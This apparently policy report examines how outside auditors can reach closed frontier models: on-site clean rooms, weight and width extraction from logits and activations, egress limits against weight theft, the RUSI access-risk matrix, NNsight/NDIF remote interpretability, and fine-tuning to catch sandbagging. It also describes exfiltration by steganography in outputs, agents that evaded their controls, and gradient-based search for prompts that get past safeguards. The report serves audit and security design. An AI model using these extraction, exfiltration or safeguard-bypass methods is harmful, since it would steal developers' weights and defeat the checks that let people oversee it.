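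Developers therefore need a way to control what auditors do with what they remember. In their January 2026 proposals for auditing frontier companies, Brundage and colleagues discuss both *clean rooms* and *clean teams*. A clean room is a controlled space like the one above, while a clean team is a small group of people who see confidential data and pass on only their conclusions. Companies use clean teams in mergers to study a rival's data, and members usually agree not to work on competing products for some time afterwards. In an AI audit, a few people could see the architecture and training methods, while their colleagues and the public saw only the findings. This works only if the members keep their word, and the developer would have trouble proving that someone had broken it.

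The room is also inconvenient, because an auditor who finds something odd and needs a new tool has to wait for the security staff to scan and load it. Step 2 also exposes the auditor's test questions to the developer. An air gap around one computer is fairly simple, but large models do not fit on one processor. Llama 3.3 70B needs two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, and the developer would have to isolate a whole group of servers for a much larger model.

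OpenAI's protocols for its four auditors include a section on a secure, on-site environment, so its arrangements may share some of these features. Anthropic's arrangement seems looser, since the team talks freely with staff and uses the company's tools, and so cannot do all its work in a sealed room.

### What on-site work gains and costs

Tlaie and Farrell wrote in 2025 that on-site evaluation was preferable to remote access but not currently feasible. Anthropic and OpenAI have since shown that it is feasible on a small scale. It does not seem to have needed new security technology, since the arrangements relied mainly on desks, company devices and contracts. It happened because both companies became willing to host auditors, after several incidents in which AI agents had evaded their controls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Tlaie co-wrote, recommends that developers start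 hosting auditors now.

Tlaie and Farrell's preference for on-site work still looks sound. A developer can control a room and the people in it more tightly than a remote connection. Auditors on site can also follow up a surprising result by asking the person who built the system or opening the relevant log, while a remote auditor can only send more prompts. Some risks can only be studied on site. METR found previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents because it could attack the real monitoring system, which customers never see. If an incident happens, auditors who already know the systems can investigate it faster.

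In principle, on-site work can also support any audit method, because auditors can run whatever the developer's own researchers run. The 2026 arrangements have not tested this. Charnock and colleagues recommend that auditors get whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and that the developer share that reason. At OpenAI, by contrast, each auditor starts with a fixed list. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. Restrictions like these take away much of the free exploration that is supposed to be the main advantage of working inside.

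The restrictions respond to a real danger. An auditor who works in the building will see things that have nothing to do with the audit, and some of them may be worth a lot to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues consider the risk to intellectual property greater than in remote evaluations. Their remedies are to supervise auditors, seat them away from unrelated work, limit what they can take off site, vet them, and stop them from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. Several of these make the audit worse. Slack is a good example, because employees discuss problems there that never reach a formal report, and they discuss unreleased products there too. A developer can't easily give an auditor the first without the second. (A secure enclave could replace some of the supervision by limiting what the software can send out, but it would do nothing about conversations.)

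On-site auditors also depend on the developer, which supplies their machines and most of their tools and decides whom they may talk to. Secret test questions are no safer on a company laptop than on the developer's servers, and Trask and colleagues worry that such questions can leak into training data by accident even when the company has promised not to keep logs. On-site work therefore suits investigations of records, monitoring and model internals better than tests that rely on a secret benchmark.

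An auditor who relies on a few approved contacts can also lose an important source of information when one of them leaves. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees working on safety. Korbak wrote on X that the promise of employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise". NPR does not report any link between the dismissals and the audits.

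These programmes also have few places for auditors. Apollo Research's pilot will take about two person-years if all six people work on it full time, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year. METR takes part in both companies' programmes, which suggests that there are few suitable auditors. Developers also have to spend staff time negotiating contracts, answering questions and reviewing reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce this burden, but they also want assessments to run continuously and auditors to publish in detail at least every three months. That would take many more auditors than the two companies now host.

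Finally, on-site work produces no technical proof of what the auditors ran. If METR tests a checkpoint and finds nothing wrong, it has to trust that OpenAI loaded the right one, and the public has to trust METR. An auditor inside the company could check the file's fingerprint more easily than one outside, but the public would still have only the auditor's word for the result. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their auditors and invited them in, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and a bank cannot choose them or narrow their task.

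## How much a restricted interface reveals about the weights

Most auditors will have to work remotely, through an interface to the developer's servers. The weights stay on those servers, but the interface returns results calculated from them, and an outsider with enough results of the right kind can work out part of the model. How much they can work out depends on whether the interface returns text, logits, activations or gradients, and on how much data it returns.

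### Logits

The program gets the logits, z, by multiplying the final list of activations, h, by a matrix of weights, W, which has one row for each token:

z = W h

In Llama 3.3 70B, the final hidden state h contains 8,192 numbers and the logit vector z contains about 128,000. Because z is computed from h, it cannot hold more independent information than h.

Suppose a tiny model has an h of two numbers, a and b, and three tokens with the logits a, b and a + b. Anyone who sees a few sets of logits will notice that the third logit is always the sum of the other two, and can conclude that all three come from only two numbers. With Llama 3.3 70B, the pattern appears after slightly more than 8,192 full sets of logits, when every new set is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the sets up to that point gives the model's *width*, the length of h.

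The same collection of logits also gives the matrix W, up to one unknown. For any invertible 8,192 × 8,192 matrix G,

(W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h

so a model with WG as its last layer and suitably altered activations would produce exactly the same logits. An outsider can find one of these equivalent matrices but cannot tell which one the developer uses. In Llama 3.3 70B this layer holds about a billion weights, or 1.5% of the total.

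*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that this worked on commercial models. OpenAI's interface did not return full logits, but it returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the full logits. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five of its models.

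| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently described the same weakness that month in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. For less than $1,000, they estimated the width of a later gpt-3.5-turbo version at about 4,096. Their raw estimate was between 4,600 and 4,650. They chose 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs push the estimate up, so the number is partly a guess.

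Knowing the last layer is not enough to run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it, and no obvious way to recover the layer before it because the earlier calculations are not linear. The attack mattered because nobody had previously extracted any exact weights from a commercial language model.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several fixes, such as refusing requests that combine score adjustment with probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the attack being slow rather than impossible. They noted that after the initial work on a model, recovering each further set of logits takes about 24 times fewer requests. Removing score adjustment would stop the known methods, but customers use it to block unwanted words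 and control the format of answers.

These fixes do little for audits, because an AL3 interface returns the full logits that the 2024 researchers had to reconstruct. A better limit is to return logits only for a short, fixed list of tokens. An auditor who wants to know how often a model answers "yes" or "no" needs logits for only two tokens. If the list has fewer tokens than the model's width, the auditor cannot work out that width, however many prompts they send.

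The leak is also useful to auditors. Each model's logits follow their own pattern, and Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one checkpoint of a small open model matched only that checkpoint's pattern. An auditor with full logits from the model customers use and the one the developer submitted for testing could therefore check whether they are the same, which is the input-verification problem again. If the logits change but the pattern does not, the developer has probably changed only its hidden instructions or part of the model. Auditors lose this check if the developer closes the leak.

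Even a few logits carry information beyond the answer to the query. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes trained on only the top 20 logits, with as few as 100 examples, recovered such information better than chance. They did worse than probes on the best layer's activations, but an auditor without access to activations could use the same method.

### Activations and gradients

Activations can reveal more than logits, because the auditor may see both a calculation's input and its output. In a single linear step, y = Wx, the input (1, 0, 0, …) returns the first column of W, the input (0, 1, 0, …) returns the second, and so on. Ordinary activations work too. If x has 8,192 numbers, any 8,192 inputs and their outputs determine W, provided that no input is a linear combination of the others. No unknown G remains, because the auditor sees both x and y.

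A square matrix of that width has 67 million weights. Solving for them takes about 270 megabytes of inputs and outputs, which an auditor could collect from roughly 6,000 words of text, although rounding would make the result less exact. Which activations an interface returns therefore matters a great deal. The function f in each layer consists of several linear steps with non-linear ones between them. An interface that returns only the lists entering and leaving each layer reveals the input and output of f, but not those of each linear step. That is a good reason for the deeper interface Shevlane suggested to start with whole layers.

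Restricting the interface makes extracting the weights harder, but nobody has shown that it makes extraction impossible. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that someone who can choose the input vectors and read a single output number per query can recover all the weights of one attention head exactly. An attention head is the part of a layer that decides how much each token draws on the others. Recovery takes about d² queries for a head of width d. The method uses two-token inputs, which reduce the head's non-linear step to a simple invertible function, leaving linear equations to solve.

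Large language models have many heads in each layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that an outsider cannot in general determine the weights of several heads together from outputs, since different weights can produce exactly the same results. This is only partly reassuring, because a thief could use any weights that behave identically to the developer's, although the researchers give no general method for finding them.

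Access to gradients reduces the number of queries needed to extract a model's weights. The simplest model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so f(x) = w·x. Its gradient with respect to x is w, so one gradient query reveals the whole model, while someone who sees only outputs needs as many queries as there are weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) extended this to networks with one hidden layer in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. For a network with d inputs and h hidden units, about h log h gradient queries are enough under mild conditions, while the number of output queries must be at least on the order of d × h. The difference arises because each gradient contains d numbers and each output only one. In their experiments on small image classifiers, gradients cut the number of queries by orders of magnitude.

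A language model is much deeper than these networks, and its input gradients mix the weights of every layer. Carlini and colleagues write that earlier extraction methods, which had worked on small networks, fail on commercial models because those models contain attention, are far larger, take text instead of freely chosen numbers, and return results with limited precision. An AL3 interface removes the last two obstacles, because the auditor can set activations directly and read exact values. The lack of any known full extraction through a customer interface is therefore weaker evidence that an auditor couldn't extract the weights.

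Gradients with respect to the weights raise the simpler problem of size. They contain one number for each weight, so a complete set for Llama 3.3 70B is as large as the model.

### What an egress limit guarantees

Developers can rule out a complete copy of the weights, even without knowing every extraction method, by limiting the total data that leaves their servers, a practice known as egress control. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes by any method. Anthropic uses egress limits for this purpose, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

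Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte, so that the file takes up one terabyte. An activation vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes up 16,384 bytes, and

10¹² ÷ 16,384 ≈ 61 million

so an auditor would have to download about 61 million vectors to receive as much data as the file contains. That sounds like plenty of room, but interpretability work uses a lot of data. If the model had 80 layers and the auditor saved the activations from all of them, each token would produce 1.3 megabytes, and 763,000 tokens would fill the terabyte. A thousand prompts of 760 tokens each would be enough.

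The limit also has to be far below the size of the file, because thieves can compress weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that weights shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 if the thief retrains the model a little afterwards. Those factors are relative to two bytes per weight, so the trillion-weight model would shrink to between 20 and 125 gigabytes.

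The evidence is better for the lower factor. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its makers used. It then scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original. The larger Qwen2-7B, with much less retraining, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight. The evidence for the higher factors is how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Llama-3-70B's weights stayed close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per weight, but the researchers did not test how well that version performed. At 0.1 bits, the trillion-weight model would take up 12.5 gigabytes and Llama-3-70B less than one, so a limit of 10 gigabytes would barely protect the first and would not protect the second.

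Time matters as much as size. Brown and colleagues modelled a hacker who has broken into the servers of a model with 1.8 trillion weights and hides pieces of it in the text sent to fake customer accounts. The theft takes

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

days, where M is the size of the model, c the fraction left after compression, E the data sent to each account per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of each message that can hide data. With 200,000 accounts, 10 pages of text each per day and 10% of it usable, the theft takes about 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days at a compression factor of 32. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, the hacker's chance of finishing rises from 0.2% to 83%. The inputs are rough estimates, and the researchers do not count the risk that more activity attracts more attention.

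An audit involves few accounts but much larger messages. An attacker could smuggle out 0.6 gigabytes a day through those 200,000 accounts, and one auditor would receive as much by downloading about 37,000 activation vectors. A developer should therefore set a single limit for the whole audit, covering every account and every kind of output. A daily limit of one gigabyte would let out 20 gigabytes over 20 working days, which is the size of the trillion-weight model compressed by a factor of 100.

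A total of 10 gigabytes would hold the activations from all 80 layers for only about 7,600 tokens, which is very little for an audit. The answer is to do the analysis on the server. Training a probe on 10,000 activation vectors means moving 164 megabytes if the auditor downloads them, while the finished probe takes up 16 kilobytes. A dishonest auditor could disguise pieces of the weights as a probe, but the limit would count those bytes as well. (The enclave test with the model GLM-5.1, described below, included a working egress pipeline.)

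Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make stolen data less useful. A developer can keep changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour, much like the unknown G above, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. They found that a thief could largely undo this for a single layer, though rebuilding the whole model seemed much harder. Using the same method on the activations that auditors read would also break the auditors' probes, which work only as long as each number keeps its meaning.

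Watermarks in the weights looked more practical. The researchers hid a 128-bit label in one layer, and it survived a round of ordinary fine-tuning without errors. A developer could mark each auditor's copy differently and trace a leaked file to the server it came from, though this would not prevent the leak. The researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the label.

### Small secrets and distillation

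An egress limit protects only against the theft of something large. Llama 3.3 70B's last layer takes up about 2.1 gigabytes and would fit within a 10-gigabyte limit. The model's width can be written in about 13 bits, so no usable limit could protect it or other short trade secrets.

The limit also doesn't stop *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. The thief uses their own model and computing power and takes only example outputs, and a million 500-word answers take up about 3 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the originals, but a rival may be satisfied with an imperfect copy.

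Rinberg and colleagues tried to find out how little data is needed to pass ability from one model to another. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempted problems from eight benchmarks, asked the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes-or-no questions about each solution, and revised its answer. With those ten bits per problem, Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and Opus had solved.

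Haiku could make most of that improvement without Opus. When it answered its own questions, it recovered 19% of such problems in a set of school mathematics, compared with 23% with Opus's help, and it did better alone on competition mathematics. Opus also had access to the correct answers. The experiment tested help with one problem at a time, which does not make Haiku better at later problems. The 3-gigabyte calculation is a stronger reason to doubt that egress limits can stop distillation.

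Developers can instead look for suspicious use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each request in an attack looks plausible on its own, and the signal builds up only over many. Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts, the threat that *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) addresses. Vetted auditors are easier to watch, since the developer knows which accounts they use. But audits normally involve thousands of automated prompts on a narrow subject, which looks much like extraction. To tell an audit from extraction, the developer would have to read the prompts, which auditors often want to keep secret.

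### RUSI's access-risk matrix

The calculations above cover only theft through an interface. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May by the think tank RUSI, lists a wider range of risks from outside access. It draws on three online workshops and consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, auditing organisations, government and the security field. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

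The taskforce settled on seven categories of risk. Model theft covers stolen weights and distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build something similar. Model manipulation means changing the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, while a safety bypass gets around its safeguards. The others are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the audit ends. The matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks combinations the taskforce considered not applicable.

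| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Exposure | Credentials | Access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
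| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

An eighth column rates the risk that someone will use the model's abilities to cause harm, which the taskforce treats as an outcome of the other risks. Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access. This kind of access includes fine-tuning, one of the best-supported audit methods.

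The matrix is least helpful on the question that matters most for deep access, because its "reading internals" category includes both reading activations and reading the weights. The high rating for theft refers to copying the weights directly, but an auditor who can download only a limited number of activations gets the same rating. De facto white-box access is meant to let auditors read activations without giving them the weights. A developer that relied on the matrix alone might refuse both kinds of access.

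Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as "merely indicative" and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings combine published research, reported incidents and the opinions of workshop participants, with no estimate of how often such incidents happen. Most of the incidents did not involve auditors. They include OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models, and charges against a former Google employee over stolen trade secrets. The list also includes the LLaMA leak, but none of the examples shows an auditor extracting weights through a restricted interface.

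The recommended controls are more useful than the ratings. The taskforce suggests guarding against theft with secure enclaves, no-export environments, limits on interface use, session logs, staff screening, and contracts that require auditors to destroy data afterwards. It suggests guarding against reconstruction by limiting the interface to what each test needs, reviewing query patterns, and banning the collection of outputs for distillation. Credentials should expire automatically. The developer is responsible for the technical measures, and both sides share responsibility for the contracts.

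The taskforce gives no figures, so a developer would have to work out how many gigabytes an auditor may take away. The controls mainly protect the developer, which could still read the auditor's test questions in the session logs.

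## Remote interpretability: NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

To train a probe on the developer's server, an auditor needs a way to send the analysis to the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free public service, already provides this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Northeastern University in Boston developed NDIF with money from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large models loaded on its servers and runs experiments that researchers write with a Python library called NNsight.

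NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) were designed to save researchers money and engineering work. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models and found that most studied small models. In 2019 and 2020, the typical newly released model was 2.7 times the size of the typical model under study, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times the size.

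### How a request runs

Suppose a researcher wants one activation vector from Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same dimensions as Llama 3.3 70B. The request takes two lines of Python:

```python
with model.trace("The capital of France is", remote=True):
    h = model.model.layers[39].output[0, -1].save()
```

The first line sets the prompt and specifies that the model runs on NDIF. The second picks the fortieth layer (Python counts from zero), takes the list of 8,192 numbers for the last token and marks it for return. NNsight delays the second line and runs it alongside the model, a technique called deferred execution.

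1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model, which gives the name and size of every part but leaves out the weights.
2. NNsight packs up the code inside the block and sends it to NDIF with the prompt.
3. NDIF puts the request in a queue for that model, which is already in the memory of a group of processors.
4. The model runs on the prompt. When it reaches a layer that the code mentions, the code receives that layer's activations and can change them before the model continues.
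5. NDIF sends back the values marked with `save` and discards the rest.

In the 2024 version, step 2 turned the code into an *intervention graph*, a list of operations with arrows showing which results feed into which. Some arrows read values out of the model's calculation and others write values back in. No arrow may lead backwards, so a value from layer 60 cannot change layer 40 in the same run. If the code replaces the activations hₗ with g(hₗ), the next layer computes

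hₗ₊₁ = g(hₗ) + f(g(hₗ); Wₗ)

and all later layers work from the changed value. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a small Llama model that completes a sentence about the Louvre with "Paris". If the code overwrites the activations for "Louvre" in an early layer with those for "Colosseum", the model answers "Rome". Researchers call this *activation patching*, and use it to find out where in a model a piece of information sits.

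NNsight has since dropped the graph. NDIF prereleased version 0.5 in June 2025 and announced that researchers could now run any code inside a request. According to a guide from NNsight's developers, the library now compiles the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which waits until the model reaches the layer it needs. The current release, 0.8.4, came out on 23 November 2026. It can also compute gradients and look inside individual layers, according to the *nnsight* page on PyPI, the main Python package index. NNsight therefore gives researchers roughly the AL3 access to open models that auditors want for closed ones.

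### One loaded model, many users

NDIF loads one copy of a model and runs everyone's requests on it in turn, whereas on a university computing cluster each researcher normally loads a separate copy. Changes to activations last only for the request that made them, so users do not affect each other's results.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed both approaches, using activation patching on 32 prompts at once. OPT is an older family of models from Meta.

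| Model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

NDIF saves time only on loading. Patching took 0.3 to 0.9 seconds longer on NDIF for every model in the test, because the request and the result have to travel over the network. A researcher who already had Llama 3.1 70B on a suitable machine would make up the loading time after about 114 patching runs. NDIF's larger benefit is that researchers don't need such a machine.

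Users who share a model also have to wait for each other's requests. In a test with 1 to 100 simulated users, each asking for the activations of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. The researchers planned to combine several users' requests into one run, which would shorten the queue.

According to NDIF's *Get Started*, the service is free and hosts models from the Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The largest model on its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, has 405 billion weights. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need an American affiliation or collaborator because public money pays for the computers, which are at the University of Illinois. People who don't program can run some experiments from a web page.

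*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller European counterpart, which runs NDIF's software on eight graphics processors at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers from seven countries used it in May and June 2025 and sent more than 700 requests on the busiest day. Most requests succeeded, though the models sometimes froze. Three models, the largest with 70 billion weights, filled all eight processors. Few users gave feedback, and about half of those who did estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time. The university has kept the server running for selected pilot users.

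### A probe trained on 1,000 prompts

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, and wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish them. For each statement i, the auditor takes the vector hᵢ of 8,192 numbers that layer 40 produces for the last token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the statement is false:

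pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hᵢ + b)))

Here w stands for the 8,192 coefficients and b for a single offset. Training starts with w at zero and repeats a small correction many times, where yᵢ is 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one:

w ← w − η · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) hᵢ

The auditor trains the probe on 800 statements and tests it on the other 200. A probe with 8,192 coefficients can fit almost any 800 labels perfectly, even random ones, so only the results on the 200 held-out statements show whether it has learned a real pattern.

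The auditor can run the training on their own computers or on the server, and can choose how much of the result to request. The sizes below assume two bytes per number.

| Arrangement | Data returned | What the auditor can do with it | What it reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the activations and train at home | 16.4 MB | Plot the vectors, spot odd or mislabelled statements, try many kinds of probe | 1,000 raw activation vectors |
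| Train on the server and download the probe | 16 KB | Compare it with other probes, or add it to activations to steer the model | One direction in the activations, and the model's width |
| Train on the server and download only the 200 held-back scores | 0.4 KB | Judge how well the probe works | Very little |

The 16 megabytes are harmless, since 1,000 vectors from a single point in the model are far too few to solve for its weights. But auditors rarely know in advance which layer and token matter. If the statements were 100 tokens long and the auditor saved the activations for every token at all 80 layers, the download would be 131 gigabytes, almost the size of the weights file. At 60 megabytes a second, the network speed in one of the 2024 tests, it would take 36 minutes. Some of Heithoff and colleagues' users waited up to half an hour for activations to download. Users asked for compressed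 results and for a way to chain steps, such as selecting activations and then probing them, in one request.

Training on the server avoids the download, but the auditor has to choose the layer, the token and the training method without seeing the data. If the probe fails, the auditor can't look at the vectors to find out why, and has to send another request and queue again. NNsight reduces the waiting with *sessions*, which bundle many runs of the model into one request and pass values from one run to the next. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include sample code for training a probe this way, but report no results from it. lmprobe's *Remote Execution* describes a separate library that trains probes on NDIF's models in a few lines of code, and warns that its developers have not fully tested the remote part.

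A small download can still carry raw activations. Each training step adds multiples of the vectors hᵢ to w, so the finished probe is a weighted sum of the training vectors. If a dishonest auditor trains a probe on one statement, the probe is that statement's activation vector times a constant. A thousand such probes would give the auditor the same 16 megabytes as the direct download. A developer that offered probe training would therefore need to set a minimum number of training prompts and still count the bytes auditors download.

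In all three arrangements, the server receives the auditor's statements and code in readable form, so the service does not suit secret test questions.

### Why NDIF does not protect the weights

NDIF has little reason to hide weights that anyone can download, and a request can return them. NDIF lists access to model parameters (the weights) among NNsight's main features. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that users cannot reach the parameters directly and work with a copy instead. This stops one user from damaging the model that the others share, but it doesn't prevent theft, because the copy contains the same weights.

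Blocking requests for parameters would not be enough to protect the weights, because NNsight also lets researchers run any part of the model on any input. One common, legitimate use of this is the *logit lens*, which feeds activations from a middle layer straight into the model's last layer to show which token the model favours at that point. But the last layer is a single linear step, so a user could recover all its weights in one request by feeding it made-up vectors. NNsight can also read the inputs and outputs of linear steps inside the other layers, which is enough to recover their weights too.

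The move from graphs to ordinary code also made requests harder to check. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool for studying models on a remote cluster. Garçon ran whatever code a researcher wrote, so the team considered it unsafe for several users to share one model, and each user needed a separate copy. A graph avoided that danger because it could contain only operations that NNsight recorded. NNsight 0.5 removed this protection by allowing any code. NDIF now restricts remote requests to a whitelist of Python modules. This may be adequate for researchers sharing public models, but a closed model would attract people with much more to gain from getting around the whitelist.

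### What a closed-model version would need

A 2024 memo from NDIF describes NNsight as a structured access interface that lets researchers change how a model runs "without taking custody of the underlying model". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage commercial developers to adopt it, saying they could do so and keep their weights secret. This is plausible, but a developer would have to change a good deal first.

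The service would need a fixed list of allowed operations. A reasonable list might include reading the activations between layers, training a probe, patching, and adding a vector to steer the model. It would exclude reading weights, computing gradients with respect to them, looking at single linear steps, and running one part of the model on inputs the auditor makes up. The old intervention graph suits this better than the current design, because a server can check a list of operations one by one before it runs anything, whereas predicting what an arbitrary program will do is very hard. However, auditors could run only the analyses the developer had anticipated. Staff could review other requests by hand, as in PySyft, but a week-long audit leaves little time for that.

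The developer would also have to hide the architecture, which NNsight reveals in step 1 when it downloads the outline of the model. The service could replace the outline with general labels and have the server match each label to a layer. lmprobe already lets users request the "middle" layers without giving a number. The service would also have to change its error messages, because current versions of NNsight return an error when a user requests a layer the model doesn't have, so a few guesses are enough to find the exact number of layers. Any full activation vector or finished probe reveals the model's width. To hide the width, the developer could return only scores, or use a fixed random matrix to compress each vector into fewer numbers, which would lose some information.

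Output limits are the other major addition. They would have to cover every route by which data leaves the server, not only `save`. NNsight also sends the user anything the code prints, so an auditor could get around a limit that counted only saved values by printing activations as text. Heithoff and colleagues plan quotas for their European service, but these ration processor time so that every team gets a fair share.

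These additions protect only the developer, which could read the auditor's code as well as the prompts. A probe for deception at a certain layer, for example, would show the developer what the auditor suspected. The auditor also could not confirm which model was running. With an open model, the auditor could check by downloading the weights and repeating the experiment elsewhere, but a closed model's weights are not available. Secure enclaves are meant to solve both problems, and a service like NDIF could in principle run inside one.

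### Access to closed models in 2026

Commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini provide only black-box access, according to NDIF. Goodfire's interpretability platform runs on OpenAI's closed models, but under a private agreement that doesn't give other auditors access.

A lack of software is probably not why developers haven't opened such a service to auditors. Anthropic had Garçon by 2021, and public tools have improved quickly since then. *vLLM-Lens* reports reading activations 10.6 times as fast as NNsight 0.6.3, in a test that did not involve remote use. Developers would still have to build most of the restrictions themselves and then accept that an outsider might find something in the activations that they had missed.

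## Remote fine-tuning and gradient services

Developers of the leading closed models don't sell access to activations, but several sell fine-tuning. The customers are mostly businesses that want a model to write in a certain style or sort documents into their own categories. The developer trains a private version for each customer and keeps it on its own servers. Auditors could use the same services, or versions built for them, to find out how further training changes a model.

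### What further training reveals

Suppose a model answers 90 of an auditor's 400 biology questions correctly, and the auditor suspects it of hiding what it knows. The auditor trains it on 20 correct answers to other biology questions and repeats the test. If the score jumps to 310, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already, because 20 answers can't teach that much biology. The sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' experiment recovered after a single example. A jump after 20,000 examples would be harder to interpret, since the model could have learned the subject from them. To check, the auditor can give the same training to a weaker model that doesn't know the subject and see how far its score rises.

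The distinction often doesn't matter to auditors who only want to estimate the upper limit of what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues think fine-tuning on the auditor's own data makes that estimate more reliable.

Auditors can also use fine-tuning to test whether a model's safeguards survive further training. The auditor counts how many harmful requests the model refuses, trains it on something harmless such as customer emails, and counts again. Tlaie and Farrell classify this comparison as needing only light grey-box access. The test matters most when ordinary customers can fine-tune the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations, recommends that auditors get fine-tuning access in those cases.

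Finally, an auditor can deliberately train away a model's refusals. If the model refuses every question about weapons, the auditor learns about its safeguards but not about what it knows. Developers can make this training unnecessary by supplying a "helpful-only" version that never had safety training, which is already part of AL1. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that they can do this through an interface, without handing over the weights. But the auditor then has to trust that the version is what the developer claims, unless they can fine-tune it to check. If a little further training raises its scores a lot, something was still suppressing its performance.

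### Using gradients to search for prompts

Auditors can also leave the model unchanged and use input gradients to look for a prompt that gets past its safeguards.

The auditor adds 20 arbitrary tokens to a harmful request and defines a loss L that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Running the model backwards gives a gradient g for each of the 20 positions. If eₐ is the list of numbers that stands for the current token and e_b the list for a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by roughly

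ΔL ≈ (e_b − eₐ) · g

If an auditor can change 20 tokens of a prompt and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, there are 2.56 million possible single-token swaps. One backward pass estimates the effect of all of them, whereas a black-box auditor would have to try each one. Because the estimates are rough, the auditor tests a few hundred of the most promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. A successful search proves that some prompt defeats the safeguard, but a failed search is only weak evidence that none exists, since a longer search or a different starting point might have worked.

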